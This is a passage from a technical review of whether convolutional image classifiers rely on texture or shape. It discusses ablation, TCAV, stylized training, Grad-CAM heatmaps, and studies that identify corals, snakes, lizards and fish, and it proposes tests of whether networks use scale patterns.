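| None | 70.6 | 50.9 | 76.4 | 53.7 |
| 300 for shape | 61.6 | 38.0 | 58.6 | 25.8 |
| 300 for texture | 66.3 | 37.6 | 55.0 | 27.9 |
| 300 for neither | 62.9 | 40.0 | 62.3 | 30.1 |

Removing the units for neither cue, which serve as a control, damaged the class scores almost as much as removing texture units did. The difference in the ImageNet network is only 2.4 points, so the experiment provides little evidence that texture units have a special role there.

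The larger losses in the stylized network are hard to interpret. The paper's other results suggest that the ImageNet scores come from a one-layer add-on and the stylized scores from a three-layer one. The experiment also measures how well an add-on can mark pixels, not whether ResNet-50 itself still recognises the bird.

Keeping only the top-ranked units and retraining the add-on gave clearer results. Texture units then worked better than shape units in the ImageNet network, and shape units worked better in the stylized one.

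### Twenty units for a ski resort

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, measured how removing units affects classification itself. Their VGG-16 sorted photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as kitchens and ski resorts, so it had no reptile classes. They set units in the last convolutional layer, conv5_3, to zero without retraining, then tested how well the network could tell one kind of scene from all the others. Guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy in this test.

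| Units removed (of 512) | Accuracy for ski resorts | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
| 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important for ski resorts | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four most important units responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Other scenes gave similar results. Removing the 20 most important units for a class lowered its accuracy to 53.0 per cent on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points. The researchers ranked the units on training images and measured the drop in accuracy on new ones, so the ranking was not based on quirks of the test images.

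These results show that a class can depend on a small part of a layer, and that overall accuracy may barely reflect this. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) makes the same point about earlier work, which had suggested that highly selective units might be unimportant or even harmful. It found that these units are crucial for recognising particular classes.

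However, Bau, Zhu and colleagues chose units by how much removing them harmed classification, and looked at the labels afterwards. To test scales, one would have to choose filters by their response to scales and then measure how much removing them harms the classification of snakes. The study's labels covered objects, parts, materials and colours, but not textures. A filter in a middle layer also feeds many later units, so removing it would probably affect more classes than removing a snow unit in the last convolutional layer.

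### Testing zebras for stripes

Ablation works badly when a texture is spread over many units that also do other things. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) look for a direction in the activations of a whole layer, so they don't have to choose units. They call this method testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV).

To test whether stripes matter for zebras, they run pictures of striped textures and a set of random pictures through the network. They train a linear classifier to separate the two sets by their activations in one layer. The concept activation vector v is the direction at right angles to the boundary, pointing towards the striped pictures. For each zebra photograph, they then calculate how the zebra score h would change if the layer's activations moved slightly in that direction:

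S = ∇h · v

In a layer with two filters, v might be (0.8, 0.6). If the zebra score rises by 2 per unit of the first filter's activation and falls by 1 per unit of the second's, S is 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0. If the two rates of change are 0.5 and −1 for another photograph, S is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S is positive.

Any set of pictures, even a random one, yields some direction. The researchers therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random pictures and discard concepts whose scores do not differ significantly from 0.5. They compared "striped", "dotted" and "zigzagged" in GoogLeNet and Inception v3. In layer 4a of GoogLeNet, "dotted" at first got a high score for zebras but failed the significance test. Among the results that passed, "striped" was always the most important texture.

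"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" also tested its method, TCAV, on networks whose reliance on captions could be measured separately. The networks were trained on photographs of cabs, cucumbers and zebras with a class name, sometimes the wrong one, written in the picture. Accuracy on pictures without captions showed whether a network had relied on the writing, and the TCAV scores closely matched these results.

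Other researchers have repeated the zebra result. *FastCAV* (2025) found it with a faster way of computing the direction. *Best of both worlds* (2021) found that stripes ranked high for zebras in four architectures, and that scores for irrelevant textures such as "dotted" can vary widely. *α-TCAV* (2026) traces such instability partly to the scoring rule, which counts a photograph as 0 or 1 no matter how close S is to zero. According to *Explaining Explainability* (2024), concept vectors can mix related concepts, depend on where a pattern appears in the picture and have inconsistent effects in different layers.

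A high TCAV score also does not show that the network depends on a concept, because the score reflects only the direction of the concept's influence in each image, not its size. If stripes raised the zebra score slightly in every photograph, the TCAV score would be the maximum of 1, even if the network would recognise every zebra without them. Ablation or cue suppression is still necessary to show that the network depends on the stripes.

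### What a test for scales would look like

No published study seems to have run either test for scales and snakes. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues tested "honeycombed" and "bumpy" textures, but on golf balls and cucumbers. *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (2026) pairs 13 labels from the Describable Textures Dataset with ImageNet classes, such as "dotted" with dalmatians.

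*Explorations in Texture Learning* reports the nearest published result. In it, Blaine Hoak and Patrick McDaniel ran all the dataset's pictures through a ResNet-50 and recorded which ImageNet class it predicted. It labelled 73.1 per cent of the "honeycombed" pictures as honeycomb and 38.1 per cent of the "striped" ones as zebra. For "scaly" pictures, the most common labels were honeycomb (13.5 per cent), tile roof (7.1 per cent) and wool (6.1 per cent). Honeycomb was also the most common label for these pictures from a deeper network, ResNet-152.

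Hoak and McDaniel conclude that the network did not associate scales with fish or reptiles. They suggest that those classes may rely more on shape or colour, or that their training pictures did not contain enough different scales. But the published table lists only the three most common classes for each texture, and reptile answers could be spread over 35 classes, whereas honeycomb has only one. If 20 snake and lizard classes each received 2 per cent of the answers, reptiles would total 40 per cent and might still not appear in the table. Adding up the answers for all reptile classes would show whether this happened, and the code is public.

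The result does show that scales alone are rarely enough to identify a particular reptile. This is unsurprising, since a close-up of scales could come from many species, whereas few animals other than zebras have black and white stripes. The answers "honeycomb" and "tile roof" also fit the earlier suggestion that the network's filters respond to cells and overlapping curves in general.

For an ablation test, researchers could rank the filters in one middle layer of an ImageNet network by how much more strongly they respond to scaly textures than to matched noise and to other textures. They would then switch off the top 10, 20 or 50 and measure accuracy for each class. As a control, they would remove equally active filters chosen at random. Classes that share only some properties with snakes would also serve as controls, and several are among those that Burgert and colleagues list as unusually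 reliant on texture.

| Classes | Why they are useful | Expected loss if the filters are specific to scales and reptiles depend on them |
|---|---|---|
| Sidewinder, American alligator | Scaly, high reliance on texture | Large |
| Chesapeake Bay retriever, bath towel | Not scaly, high reliance on texture | Small |
| Salamanders | Lizard-like outline, smooth skin | Small |
| Tile roof, chain mail | Repeated curves, not animals | Small |

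If removing the filters also greatly reduced accuracy on retrievers and towels, that would mean the filters carry fine detail of all kinds. If accuracy fell only for reptiles, tile roofs and chain mail, "overlapping curves" would be a better description than "scales".

A second run could use photographs in which only the animal's skin has been smoothed. If the filters matter because they respond to scales, switching them off should hurt classification much less when the scales are gone. A large drop would mean that the filters also respond to something else the classifier uses, such as the edge of the head.

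The main risk with TCAV is the choice of example pictures. If many of the scaly pictures show part of a snake, TCAV may learn a direction for snakes, which would raise the score for "king snake" whether or not the image classifier relies on scales. Tight crops of fish skin, pine cones and roof tiles would avoid this. The comparison pictures should include honeycombs and wire mesh, so that the direction represents scales rather than repeated cells in general.

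### Training on paintings

Ablation tests what a trained network uses. Researchers can test whether a convolutional network has to rely on texture by making texture useless during training. Geirhos and colleagues did this with Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet in which each photograph has the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. A lemur may have the brushwork of a seascape, so its texture no longer helps to identify it.

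BagNets provide a check that the procedure works. With 9-pixel patches, the network's five best guesses included the right class for only 10.0 per cent of stylized pictures, compared with 70.0 per cent of ordinary ones. With 33-pixel patches, the figure for stylized pictures was 48.9 per cent, compared with 79.0 per cent for ResNet-50. Very small patches are nearly useless for classifying stylized pictures, but patches the size of an eye or a beak still help a good deal.

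Training on stylized pictures raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22 to 81 per cent. The table shows how this affected accuracy on ordinary photographs. The last column is a score for finding and labelling objects in PASCAL VOC photographs.

| Training images | ImageNet, first guess right | ImageNet, right class in top five | Object detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 92.9% | 70.7 |
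| Stylized | 60.2% | 82.6% | 70.6 |
| Both | 74.6% | 92.1% | 74.0 |
| Both, then ImageNet again | 76.7% | 93.3% | 75.1 |

The network trained only on stylized pictures lost 16 points of first-guess accuracy on ordinary photographs. It had never seen an ordinary photograph, so ignoring texture does not account for the whole drop. The drop was far larger for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and tested on stylized pictures, which had the right class among its five best guesses for only 16.4 per cent of them.

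### Crops, colours and training goals

Training on paintings is an extreme way to change how much a network relies on texture. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) looked for ordinary features of training that have a similar effect.

They first trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 from scratch on pictures whose shape and texture conflicted, labelled by either shape or texture. In one set, small copies of one letter formed a large letter, such as an H made of many small S's. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet did so with fewer examples and less training. Convolutional networks can therefore easily learn such shapes when the labels require it.

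In standard ImageNet training, the network trains on a random crop of each photograph, which may cover as little as 8 per cent of it. A small crop of a crocodile shows skin but no outline. When the crops came from the centre instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5 to 28.4 per cent, and shape bias also rose in AlexNet, VGG-16 and a version of Inception. Random changes to the training pictures raised shape bias further. Each row below adds one change to those above it.

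| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Shape answers | Texture answers | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% |
| + colour distortion | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% |
| + blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% |
| + noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% |
| + crops of at least 64% of the photograph | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% |
| + changes applied more often | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% |
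| + three times as much training | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% |

A network can learn to classify these images by shape more than texture without training on painted surfaces. Colour distortion and blur do not lower accuracy, while the larger crops lower it by 2.4 points.

The training goal mattered less. Hermann and colleagues compared training on labels with four goals that need no labels, such as predicting how far a picture has been rotated. Of the four, SimCLR, which trains a network to give similar activations for altered copies of the same photograph, gave ResNet-50 the highest shape bias, at 37.0 per cent. But a network trained with labels and the same alterations reached 40.4 per cent, so the alterations explain the gain better than the goal does.

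Architecture also had modest effects. Among 16 networks with high ImageNet accuracy, the more accurate ones tended to have a higher shape bias. Replacing every convolution in a ResNet-50 with attention, which weights nearby positions by their content, lowered the shape bias only from 23.2 to 20.2 per cent. Three networks designed to resemble the primate visual system had shape biases ranging from 14.9 to 36.7 per cent.

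### Shape information that the answer ignores

A network that classifies images by texture may still contain information about shape. Hermann and colleagues froze two ImageNet networks and trained simple classifiers to identify either the shape or the texture of conflict images from the networks' activations. With 16 classes, random guessing would be correct 6.25 per cent of the time.

At the end of AlexNet's convolutional layers, the classifiers identified the shape 77.9 per cent of the time and the texture 65.6 per cent, but AlexNet itself named the shape's class for fewer than one image in five. In ResNet-50's last convolutional layer, the classifiers identified the shape 66.2 per cent of the time and the texture 80.9 per cent. Accuracy for shape fell in later layers, where AlexNet combines its features and ResNet-50 averages them over the image. The *Shape or Texture* index for shape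 also fell in AlexNet's final layers.

AlexNet's preference for texture therefore arises partly after the convolutional layers, and counting its mid-level texture filters would not predict it. The classifiers may use features that the network does not, but that is consistent with this explanation, because they can only use information that is already present.

### Three changes inside the network

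Several methods reduce reliance on texture by changing how activations pass through the network. They differ in what they treat as texture, which affects how each would handle scales.

Informative dropout, which Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Informative Dropout for Robust Representation Learning*, defines texture by repetition. During training, it switches off activations more often where a small patch p resembles the patches q around it. The information in a patch is

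I(p) = −log Σ exp(−‖p − q‖² / 2h²)

apart from a constant, and the chance of switching off the activation is proportional to exp(−I/T). The constants h and T set how similar patches must be and how strongly repetition counts. If a patch and its eight neighbours show identical scales, the sum is 9. For an eye that resembles nothing around it, the sum is about 1, since the patch is compared with itself too. With T at 1, the method is then nine times as likely to switch off the activation for the scale.

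When the researchers cut images into 16 pieces and shuffled them, a network trained with this method kept 79.9 per cent of its original accuracy, compared with 93.0 per cent for an ordinary network. This shows that it depends more on how the parts of an image are arranged. The method would suppress small scales during training but could spare large ones, because a patch that covers only part of a scale may not resemble its neighbours. Shi and colleagues note that the method emphasises a cat's stripes while suppressing its fur.

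In *Emergence of Shape Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks through Activation Sparsity*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) keep only the strongest activations in each filter's map and set the rest to zero. A conv3 map in AlexNet has 169 places, so keeping 10 per cent leaves about 17. A filter that responds to scales at 80 places would lose most of its activations, while one that responds to an eye at two places would keep both.

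Applying this to trained AlexNet and VGG-16 networks, without retraining them, clearly raised their shape bias. With 10 or 20 per cent of activations kept, their shape bias matched or exceeded that of the best vision transformers in the comparison. The filters were unchanged, so this is direct evidence that a network's shape bias doesn't depend only on what its filters detect. The researchers also trained a smaller ResNet on ten ImageNet classes with 20 per cent of activations kept in one layer. Its accuracy rose from 49.3 to 55.4 per cent on stylized test pictures and rose slightly on ordinary ones.

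In *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026) spread out the places that a pooling window compares. A window three places wide normally takes the largest of three neighbouring values. With a dilation of 2, it skips every other place, so the three values it compares span five places. They made this change in a ResNeXt-50, a relative of ResNet-50, kept its filters fixed and retrained only the final layer for each new set of images.

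| Images | Ordinary pooling | Dilated pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 84.7% | 86.4% |
| Silhouettes | 92.9% | 93.4% |
| Sketches | 54.5% | 53.6% |
| Anime faces | 70.8% | 69.2% |
| Describable textures | 46.6% | 42.9% |
| Dog breeds | 71.5% | 58.7% |

Sawada and colleagues interpret this pattern as a shift towards shape. But they did not test conflict images, and accuracy fell on four of the six sets, including sketches, which contain hardly any texture. The later filters also receive input unlike any in training, which could hurt fine distinctions of any kind. The large loss for dog breeds still suggests that snake identification could suffer too, since both tasks involve separating animals with similar outlines.

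### Does stylized training make networks use shape more?

Geirhos and colleagues found that the network trained on stylized pictures handled almost every kind of image distortion they tried better than the ordinary one, and they attributed this to its use of shape. Another possible explanation is that training on thousands of painted surfaces taught the network to ignore surface disturbances.

Shape bias can't separate these explanations, because it rises whenever texture answers fall. When Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to detect rotation instead of naming objects, its shape bias rose from 21.9 to 32.3 per cent. But shape answers rose only from 13.5 to 14.2 per cent of all images, while texture answers fell from 48.2 to 29.8 per cent.

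The strongest evidence that some of the benefits don't require shape comes from the network trained on both ordinary and stylized pictures and then on ImageNet again. It was the best at classification and object detection in Geirhos and colleagues' comparison. Yet Islam and colleagues recovered objects' outlines from its activations slightly less well than from an ordinary network's, on both kinds of pictures. Its shape share in the last stage was 18.4 per cent, barely above the ordinary network's 17.0.

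The network trained only on stylized pictures did change more. On stylized test pictures, the add-on marked the object with an IoU of 60.3 per cent, compared with 45.7 per cent for the ordinary network. But in one example the network correctly classified a bird although the add-on could recover only part of the bird's outline. The same network was worse than the ordinary one at recognising blurred images. Blur leaves large outlines mostly intact, so a network that relied on them should have classified blurred images well. The brushstrokes in stylized pictures have many sharp edges, and the network may have learned to rely on those instead.

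Greater robustness is also weak evidence that networks trained with other methods use shape. In *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs*, Ranabhat, Wang and colleagues (2025) added two training penalties meant to encourage the use of shape and tested them on small images with 19 kinds of distortion. Average accuracy rose from 68.3 to 68.6 and 69.1 per cent. They did not measure shape bias. Another method, which copies a form of inhibition found in the brain, reached 70.3 per cent, mostly by resisting noise.

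When Hermann and colleagues changed the training pictures, the number of shape answers more than tripled and accuracy on hand-drawn sketches rose from 22.4 to 30.5 per cent. Sketches have almost no surface texture, so the network must have become better at using contours. Doshi and colleagues' test with rearranged pieces suggests that these are mostly local contours, because stylized training helped little or not at all on it.

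### How much is learned and how much is built in

The table compares how far different changes moved ResNet-50's shape bias. The starting points differ a little because the researchers trained their own copies.

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stylized pictures instead of photographs | 22% | 81% |
| All of Hermann and colleagues' changes to pictures, crops and training time | 19.5% | 62.2% |
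| Central instead of random crops | 19.5% | 28.4% |
| SimCLR instead of labels, same alterations | 40.4% | 37.0% |
| Attention instead of convolution | 23.2% | 20.2% |

By this measure, the training pictures matter far more than convolution. Convolution is not enough to cause a preference for texture, since the same architecture can learn the opposite preference. It is also not necessary, since the network with attention preferred texture just as strongly. That network still combined information only within windows seven places wide, so the experiment does not rule out a role for local processing.

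Architecture sets some limits, since a BagNet with 9-pixel patches cannot learn global shape from any training set. The sparsity experiments also show that passing on fewer activations can shift a network towards shape without new training. But ordinary networks seem to rely on texture mainly because they are trained on photographs in which surfaces are informative and on crops that often cut off the object's outline.

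Hermann and colleagues' network lost 5.5 points of accuracy over all of ImageNet. If networks learn most from surfaces where outlines are a poor guide, that loss should be concentrated in groups such as snakes and dog breeds. Comparing this network's errors on the 17 snake classes with those of a standard ResNet-50 would test this. If this network confused king snakes and garter snakes more often, but didn't mistake snakes for other animals more often, that would suggest that the standard network uses skin pattern mainly to tell one snake from another.

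## Classifiers of reptiles, fish and corals

Biologists have trained many classifiers on images of scaled skin and coral, usually starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet. Most wanted to identify species or individuals, so they measured accuracy and seldom tested which cues the classifier used. But some of their images happen to remove a cue, as an experiment would. For example, a photograph taken very close to a coral leaves out its outline, and a crop of a fish's head leaves out its body.

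### Coral surfaces without the colony

In *Towards Highly Accurate Coral Texture Images Classification Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Gómez-Ríos, Tabik and colleagues (2018) used two collections of close-up image patches. EILAT, from the Red Sea, has 1,123 patches of 64 by 64 pixels in eight classes, including brain coral, dead coral and sand. RSMAS, from divers at the University of Miami, has 766 patches of 256 by 256 pixels in 14 classes, most of them corals. The patches show part of a surface but not the form of the whole colony.

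The researchers took networks trained on ImageNet, replaced the last layer with two new ones and trained only those two, leaving all the convolutional filters unchanged. The table compares the results with those of an earlier method that used hand-designed features.

| Method | EILAT | RSMAS |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed features | 95.8% | 92.7% |
| Inception v3 | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 97.9% | 97.7% |
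| ResNet-152 | 97.9% | 98.0% |
| DenseNet-161 | 93.8% | 91.1% |

Filters trained on ImageNet photographs carry enough information to tell coral surfaces apart, even though only two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, brain coral and coral reef, show coral. This is good evidence about whole layers, but not about any single filter.

Some of that information may be colour. The best set of hand-designed features for these collections included two colour histograms as well as three measures of texture, and the networks were also given colour patches. Testing them on greyscale patches would show how much they relied on colour. EILAT's patches are pieces of larger photographs, so if pieces of one photograph ended up in both the training and the test set, a network could match them by their lighting or the colour of the water.

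### Whole colonies

In 2019, Gómez-Ríos, Tabik and colleagues added StructureRSMAS, 409 photographs of whole colonies from the same 14 classes, in *Coral species identification with texture or structure images using a two-level classifier*. Their system uses three ResNets. One sorts photographs into close-ups and whole colonies, then passes each to one of two species classifiers. *Coral classification in underwater images using a dual-branch deep learning framework* (Sa-ngadsup and Koopipat, 2026) gives the system's accuracy as 98.4 per cent for close-ups and 85.3 per cent for colonies.

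Sa-ngadsup and Koopipat trained each network on both kinds of photograph together. The table gives each network's results from the best of five training runs. The "detail map" shows only fine changes in brightness.

| Input and network | Close-ups (115 images) | Colonies (60 images) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary colour, ResNet-18 | 98.3% | 83.3% |
| Ordinary colour, ResNet-50 | 99.1% | 76.7% |
| Colour separated from brightness, ResNet-18 | 98.3% | 86.7% |
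| The same, plus detail map | 96.5% | 88.3% |
| Detail map only, small network | 20.0% | 15.0% |

ResNet-50 misclassified one of 115 coral close-ups and 14 of 60 photographs of whole colonies. Sa-ngadsup and Koopipat conclude that such networks depend on fine texture. The gap is too large to be chance, but it has other possible causes. The networks had about half as many colony photographs as close-ups to learn from, and the colony photographs came from many websites and showed more of the surroundings. They also still show the coral's surface, at a smaller size. Better training may close part of the gap, since a later thesis, *Creation and evaluation of deep learning models*, reports 91.4 per cent for whole colonies.

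The size of the gap is also a poor measure of how well a network classifies both kinds of image. The network that received only the detail map had the smallest gap, five points, because it was bad at both. Its low accuracy doesn't show that fine detail is useless, since the network was small and had no ImageNet training.

The errors are better evidence about texture and structure than the gap is. On close-ups, ResNet-152 tended to confuse elkhorn coral (*Acropora palmata*) with staghorn coral (*Acropora cervicornis*). The most visible difference between the two is their branches, which are broad and flat in elkhorn and thin and round in staghorn. On whole colonies, Sa-ngadsup and Koopipat's combined network confused staghorn coral with gorgonians, which are soft corals that also branch. A network that used only surface texture would be less likely to make that mistake, so this one probably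 used the colony's form when it was visible. But with about four test images per class, a few photographs could have produced this pattern of errors.

Many corals differ in both shape and texture. *ReefNet* (2025), a large dataset of reef images, describes pillar coral as tall columns with a furry texture. Researchers could test which of these a network uses by making two kinds of image from the same photograph, one by cutting patches from inside the colony and the other by smoothing the surface inside its outline. The species, camera and lighting would then be identical.

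### Snake species

Theera-Ampornpunt, Treepong and Buaphet (2026), in *Deep Learning for Snake Species Identification to Support Snakebite Treatment*, trained six networks on 164,898 photographs of 1,599 snake species. The best network, CAFormer-S18, uses convolution in its first two stages and attention in the last two. It identified the correct species about 80% of the time when it was also given the country.

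The study did not test scales directly, but the closest it came was changing the image resolution. Compared with the error rate at 448 pixels across, the rate was 18 per cent higher at 336 pixels and 56 per cent higher at 224. An error rate of 20 per cent at full size, for example, would rise to about 31 per cent at half size. At half size, a scale 8 pixels wide shrinks to 4, which leaves few pixels to show its rim.

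Theera-Ampornpunt and colleagues attribute the benefit of higher resolution to details of both scale patterns and body shape. Lower resolution also blurs the eyes and any narrow stripes, and it makes a snake that fills only a corner of the picture hard to see. The result is consistent with the network using scales, but it would look much the same if the network used head shape. Some features of scales are too small to see at either resolution. Taxonomists classify lizards partly by fine ornament on the scales, as *A mobile hybrid deep learning approach for classifying 3D-like representations* explains, and an 8-pixel scale is too small to show that ornament.

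Durso, Moorthy and colleagues (2021), in *Supervised Learning Computer Vision Benchmark for Snake Species Identification From Photographs*, compared a network with people on 45 snake species. Both easily recognised *Boa constrictor*, but often confused plain green species with one another, and blotched brown species with one another. Plain green snakes still have scales, so the scales evidently weren't enough to separate them in these photographs. The colour markings on other snakes may therefore matter more than the shape of their scales, though green species may also have unusually similar scales.

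### Sand, leaves and countries

In Theera-Ampornpunt and colleagues' study, withholding the country raised the error rate by 85 per cent, more than any other change they tried. An average country in their data has about 17 of the 1,599 species, so knowing the country rules out most wrong answers. A background that reveals the region, such as desert sand or rainforest leaves, could help a network in the same way. The researchers acknowledge that location can affect a photograph's surroundings and lighting.

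*Solutions for Fine-grained and Long-tailed Snake Species Recognition in SnakeCLEF 2022* (2022) describes some earlier snake classifiers that first cropped the photograph to the animal. Cropping removes much of the background, but a rectangular crop around a coiled snake still contains sand or leaves between the coils. The crop also keeps the snake's colours and outline, so it can't show which of them the network uses.

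### A heatmap over a wolf snake

Researchers often use heatmaps to check whether a network based its prediction on the animal. In *Development of a deep learning based framework*, Manna, Wagle and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNeXt-50 to tell venomous Indian snakes from harmless ones. It classified 207 of 214 test photographs correctly. For a wolf snake, which is harmless, the heatmap was strongest along the body. For a Malabar pit viper, it was strongest on the head and upper body.

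These heatmaps come from Grad-CAM++, a refinement of the method in *Grad-CAM* (2016). The basic version starts from the activation maps Aₖ of a late layer. For each filter k, it calculates how much the score S for the chosen class would rise if the filter's activation rose slightly, and averages this over all N places in the map:

αₖ = (1/N) · Σ ∂S/∂Aₖ(x, y)

The heat at each place is then the sum of all the activations there, weighted by these averages, with negative results set to zero:

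heat(x, y) = max(0, Σ αₖ · Aₖ(x, y))

The sum over filters is what makes the result ambiguous. Suppose three networks classify the same wolf snake, one by the rims of its scales, one by its pale bands and one by the edge of its body. The figures show what each kind of filter adds to the heat at one place on the snake's side:

```
             scale rims    pale bands    body edge    heat
network 1        6             0             0          6
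network 2        0             6             0          6
network 3        0             0             6          6
```

All three heatmaps have the same value there. They show where the evidence lies, but not whether it is scale pattern, colour or contour.

The location is also rough. The last convolutional layer of a ResNeXt-50 divides a 320-pixel photograph into a 10-by-10 grid, so each cell covers 16 scales if a scale is 8 pixels wide. As with ResNet-50, the receptive field at this depth is wider than the photograph. A filter can therefore be active in the middle of the snake's body because of the body's outline or even the ground next to it.

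Manna and colleagues list scale patterns among the features their network focuses on, along with head shape, body contour and the proportions of head and body. The heatmaps can't separate the effects of these features. They are evidence against heavy reliance on distant background, but testing the network with the background replaced would give stronger evidence. The photographs came from snakebite patients, the emergency department, roadkill and field trips. If venomous snakes came more often from one of these sources, the setting alone would be a clue to whether a snake was venomous.

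### Telling individual lizards and turtles apart

Identifying individuals is in some ways a better test of surface patterns than identifying species, because two lizards of the same species have nearly the same outline. In *Genotyping validates the efficacy of photographic identification in a capture‐mark‐recapture study*, researchers photographed the heads of 863 prairie lizards and marked up to 30 points on each where scales meet. A program then compared the positions of these points, without using colour, and genetic tests supported the matches. The arrangement of the scales therefore contains enough information to identify a lizard, though the program used no neural network and relied on people to mark the points.

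*Movement Patterns and Use of Habitat Corridors in Lacerta viridis* identifies green lizards by the shape of their head scales and the colour pattern within those scales. The researchers left out young animals because their colours change until they are about two years old. That change could help show whether a network relies on colour or on the arrangement of the scales. Researchers could train it on photographs of young lizards and test it on the same lizards as adults. If the scale arrangement stays the same, a network that relies on it should still recognise them, whereas one that relies on colour should mostly fail.

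Alcaraz, Albalat-Oliver and colleagues (2026) published 4,619 images of 1,009 lizards of a related species, photographed over 15 years, in *A long-term photographic dataset for individual identification of the Balearic wall lizard*. The dataset includes crops of the scale pattern on the belly, which exclude the head and background but keep the colour.

Sea turtles have large scales on the sides of their faces. *The Need and Status of Sea Turtle Conservation* (2021), a survey, describes a method that identified loggerheads from the markings behind their eyes with an average accuracy of 68 to 100 per cent, depending on the trial. Another method compares the shapes of the facial scales, but its results get much worse if the marked region of scales shifts even slightly.

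Background affects identification even for turtles in open water. *Animal Identification with Independent Foreground and Background Modeling* (2024) used 8,729 photographs of 438 loggerheads and tested its method on photographs from later years than the training set. The method, which separates the turtle from the background and also uses the date of each photograph, raised accuracy by 9.2 percentage points over the researchers' own baseline. Because the method uses dates, not all of the gain comes from removing the background. Removing the background also doesn't isolate the facial scales, since the flippers, shell and outline remain.

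### Body patterns in fish

In *A contrastive learning approach for individual re-identification in a wild fish population*, Olsen, Sørdalen and colleagues (2023) use the mid-level filters learned from ImageNet more directly than the other studies do. They cut an Inception v3 network off at a middle layer, averaged each filter's activations over the image and turned the averages into a list of 128 numbers. Training moved the lists for two photographs of the same fish closer together and those for different fish further apart. To identify a new photograph, the system finds the stored photograph with the most similar list.

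The fish were 513 corkwing wrasse from the Norwegian coast, caught and photographed repeatedly over several years. This species has a high-contrast pattern on the head, so the researchers compared crops of the head with crops of the whole body.

| Crop | Right on first guess | Right within five guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Head | 35.3% | 56.5% |
| Whole body | 20.4% | 38.9% |

Random guessing would be right about 0.2 per cent of the time. Averaging the activations discards their positions, so the result is consistent with the classifier using pattern rather than overall outline, although a mid-level filter can still respond to an eye or the edge of the mouth. Olsen and colleagues point out that the higher score for heads may partly reflect resolution. Both crops are scaled to fit a 224-pixel input, so if the head is a quarter of the fish's length, the head crop shows its pattern at four times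 the size. Shrinking the head crop to 56 pixels and enlarging it again would remove this advantage.

A study of farmed salmon shows how lighting can produce misleading results. In *Patch Ensembles for Robust Salmon Re-Identification with Weak Trajectory Labels*, Høgstedt, Schellewald and colleagues (2026) trained networks to recognise individual fish from short video tracks. They tested each network on new fish, first within one track and then between two cameras six metres apart. They scored the networks by mean average precision, which is 1 if a network always ranks every other photograph of the same fish ahead of all photographs of different fish.

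| Part of the fish | Same track | Other camera |
|---|---|---|
| Whole fish | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| Whole fish, convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.27 |
| Front of body, lower half | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Front of body, upper half | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| Head | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| Dorsal fin | 0.86 | 0.53 |

Images of the whole fish gave the best result within a track, but between cameras, images of one patch of the lower body did better, even though the whole-fish images include that patch. The networks given whole-fish images had apparently learned cues that stay the same only within a track, such as the lighting. Testing only within tracks would have made these networks appear to be good at recognizing the salmon's spots.

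The upper half of the body is also patterned skin, yet it did much worse than the lower half. Høgstedt and colleagues suggest that the lower half looks more similar from different angles because it is flatter. The comparison used only 18 fish, which they found by checking matches that earlier networks had proposed, so fish that are hard to recognise may be missing.

### Which filters are still ImageNet's?

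Retraining complicates any conclusion about ImageNet filters. If a snake classifier depended on scales, its filters might have learned to detect them from the snake photographs rather than from ImageNet. The amount of retraining varies widely between studies.

| Study | Starting network | What stayed fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Gómez-Ríos and colleagues, coral patches | ImageNet-trained | All convolutional filters |
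| Olsen and colleagues, wrasse | ImageNet-trained | Layers before the 18th |
| Høgstedt and colleagues, salmon | DINOv3, trained without class labels | First half of the weights |
| Theera-Ampornpunt and colleagues, snakes | ImageNet-trained | Nothing after the first stage of training |

Only the coral patch study tests ImageNet filters without changing them. The wrasse study retrained many of the middle layers, and the salmon study provides little evidence about ImageNet filters. For snakes, researchers could freeze all the filters, train a new last layer and compare the network's accuracy with that of the fully retrained network. If the frozen network confused species with similar markings far more often than the retrained one, that would suggest that retraining had added detectors for finer details of the skin.

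### Separating scales from markings

None of these studies changes an animal's scales while keeping its colours and outline the same. They show that surfaces contain useful information, and that networks can use parts of an animal without its full outline. They don't establish whether a snake classifier uses the scales or the bands and blotches that cover many scales.

The difference in size makes it possible to separate the two. Gaussian blur with width σ reduces the contrast of a smooth wave pattern that repeats every p pixels to

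contrast left = exp(−2π²σ²/p²)

With σ at 4 pixels, this gives:

| Pattern on the skin | Repeats every | Contrast left |
|---|---|---|
| Small scales | 8 pixels | 1% |
| Larger scales or fine mottling | 16 pixels | 29% |
| Broad bands | 64 pixels | 93% |

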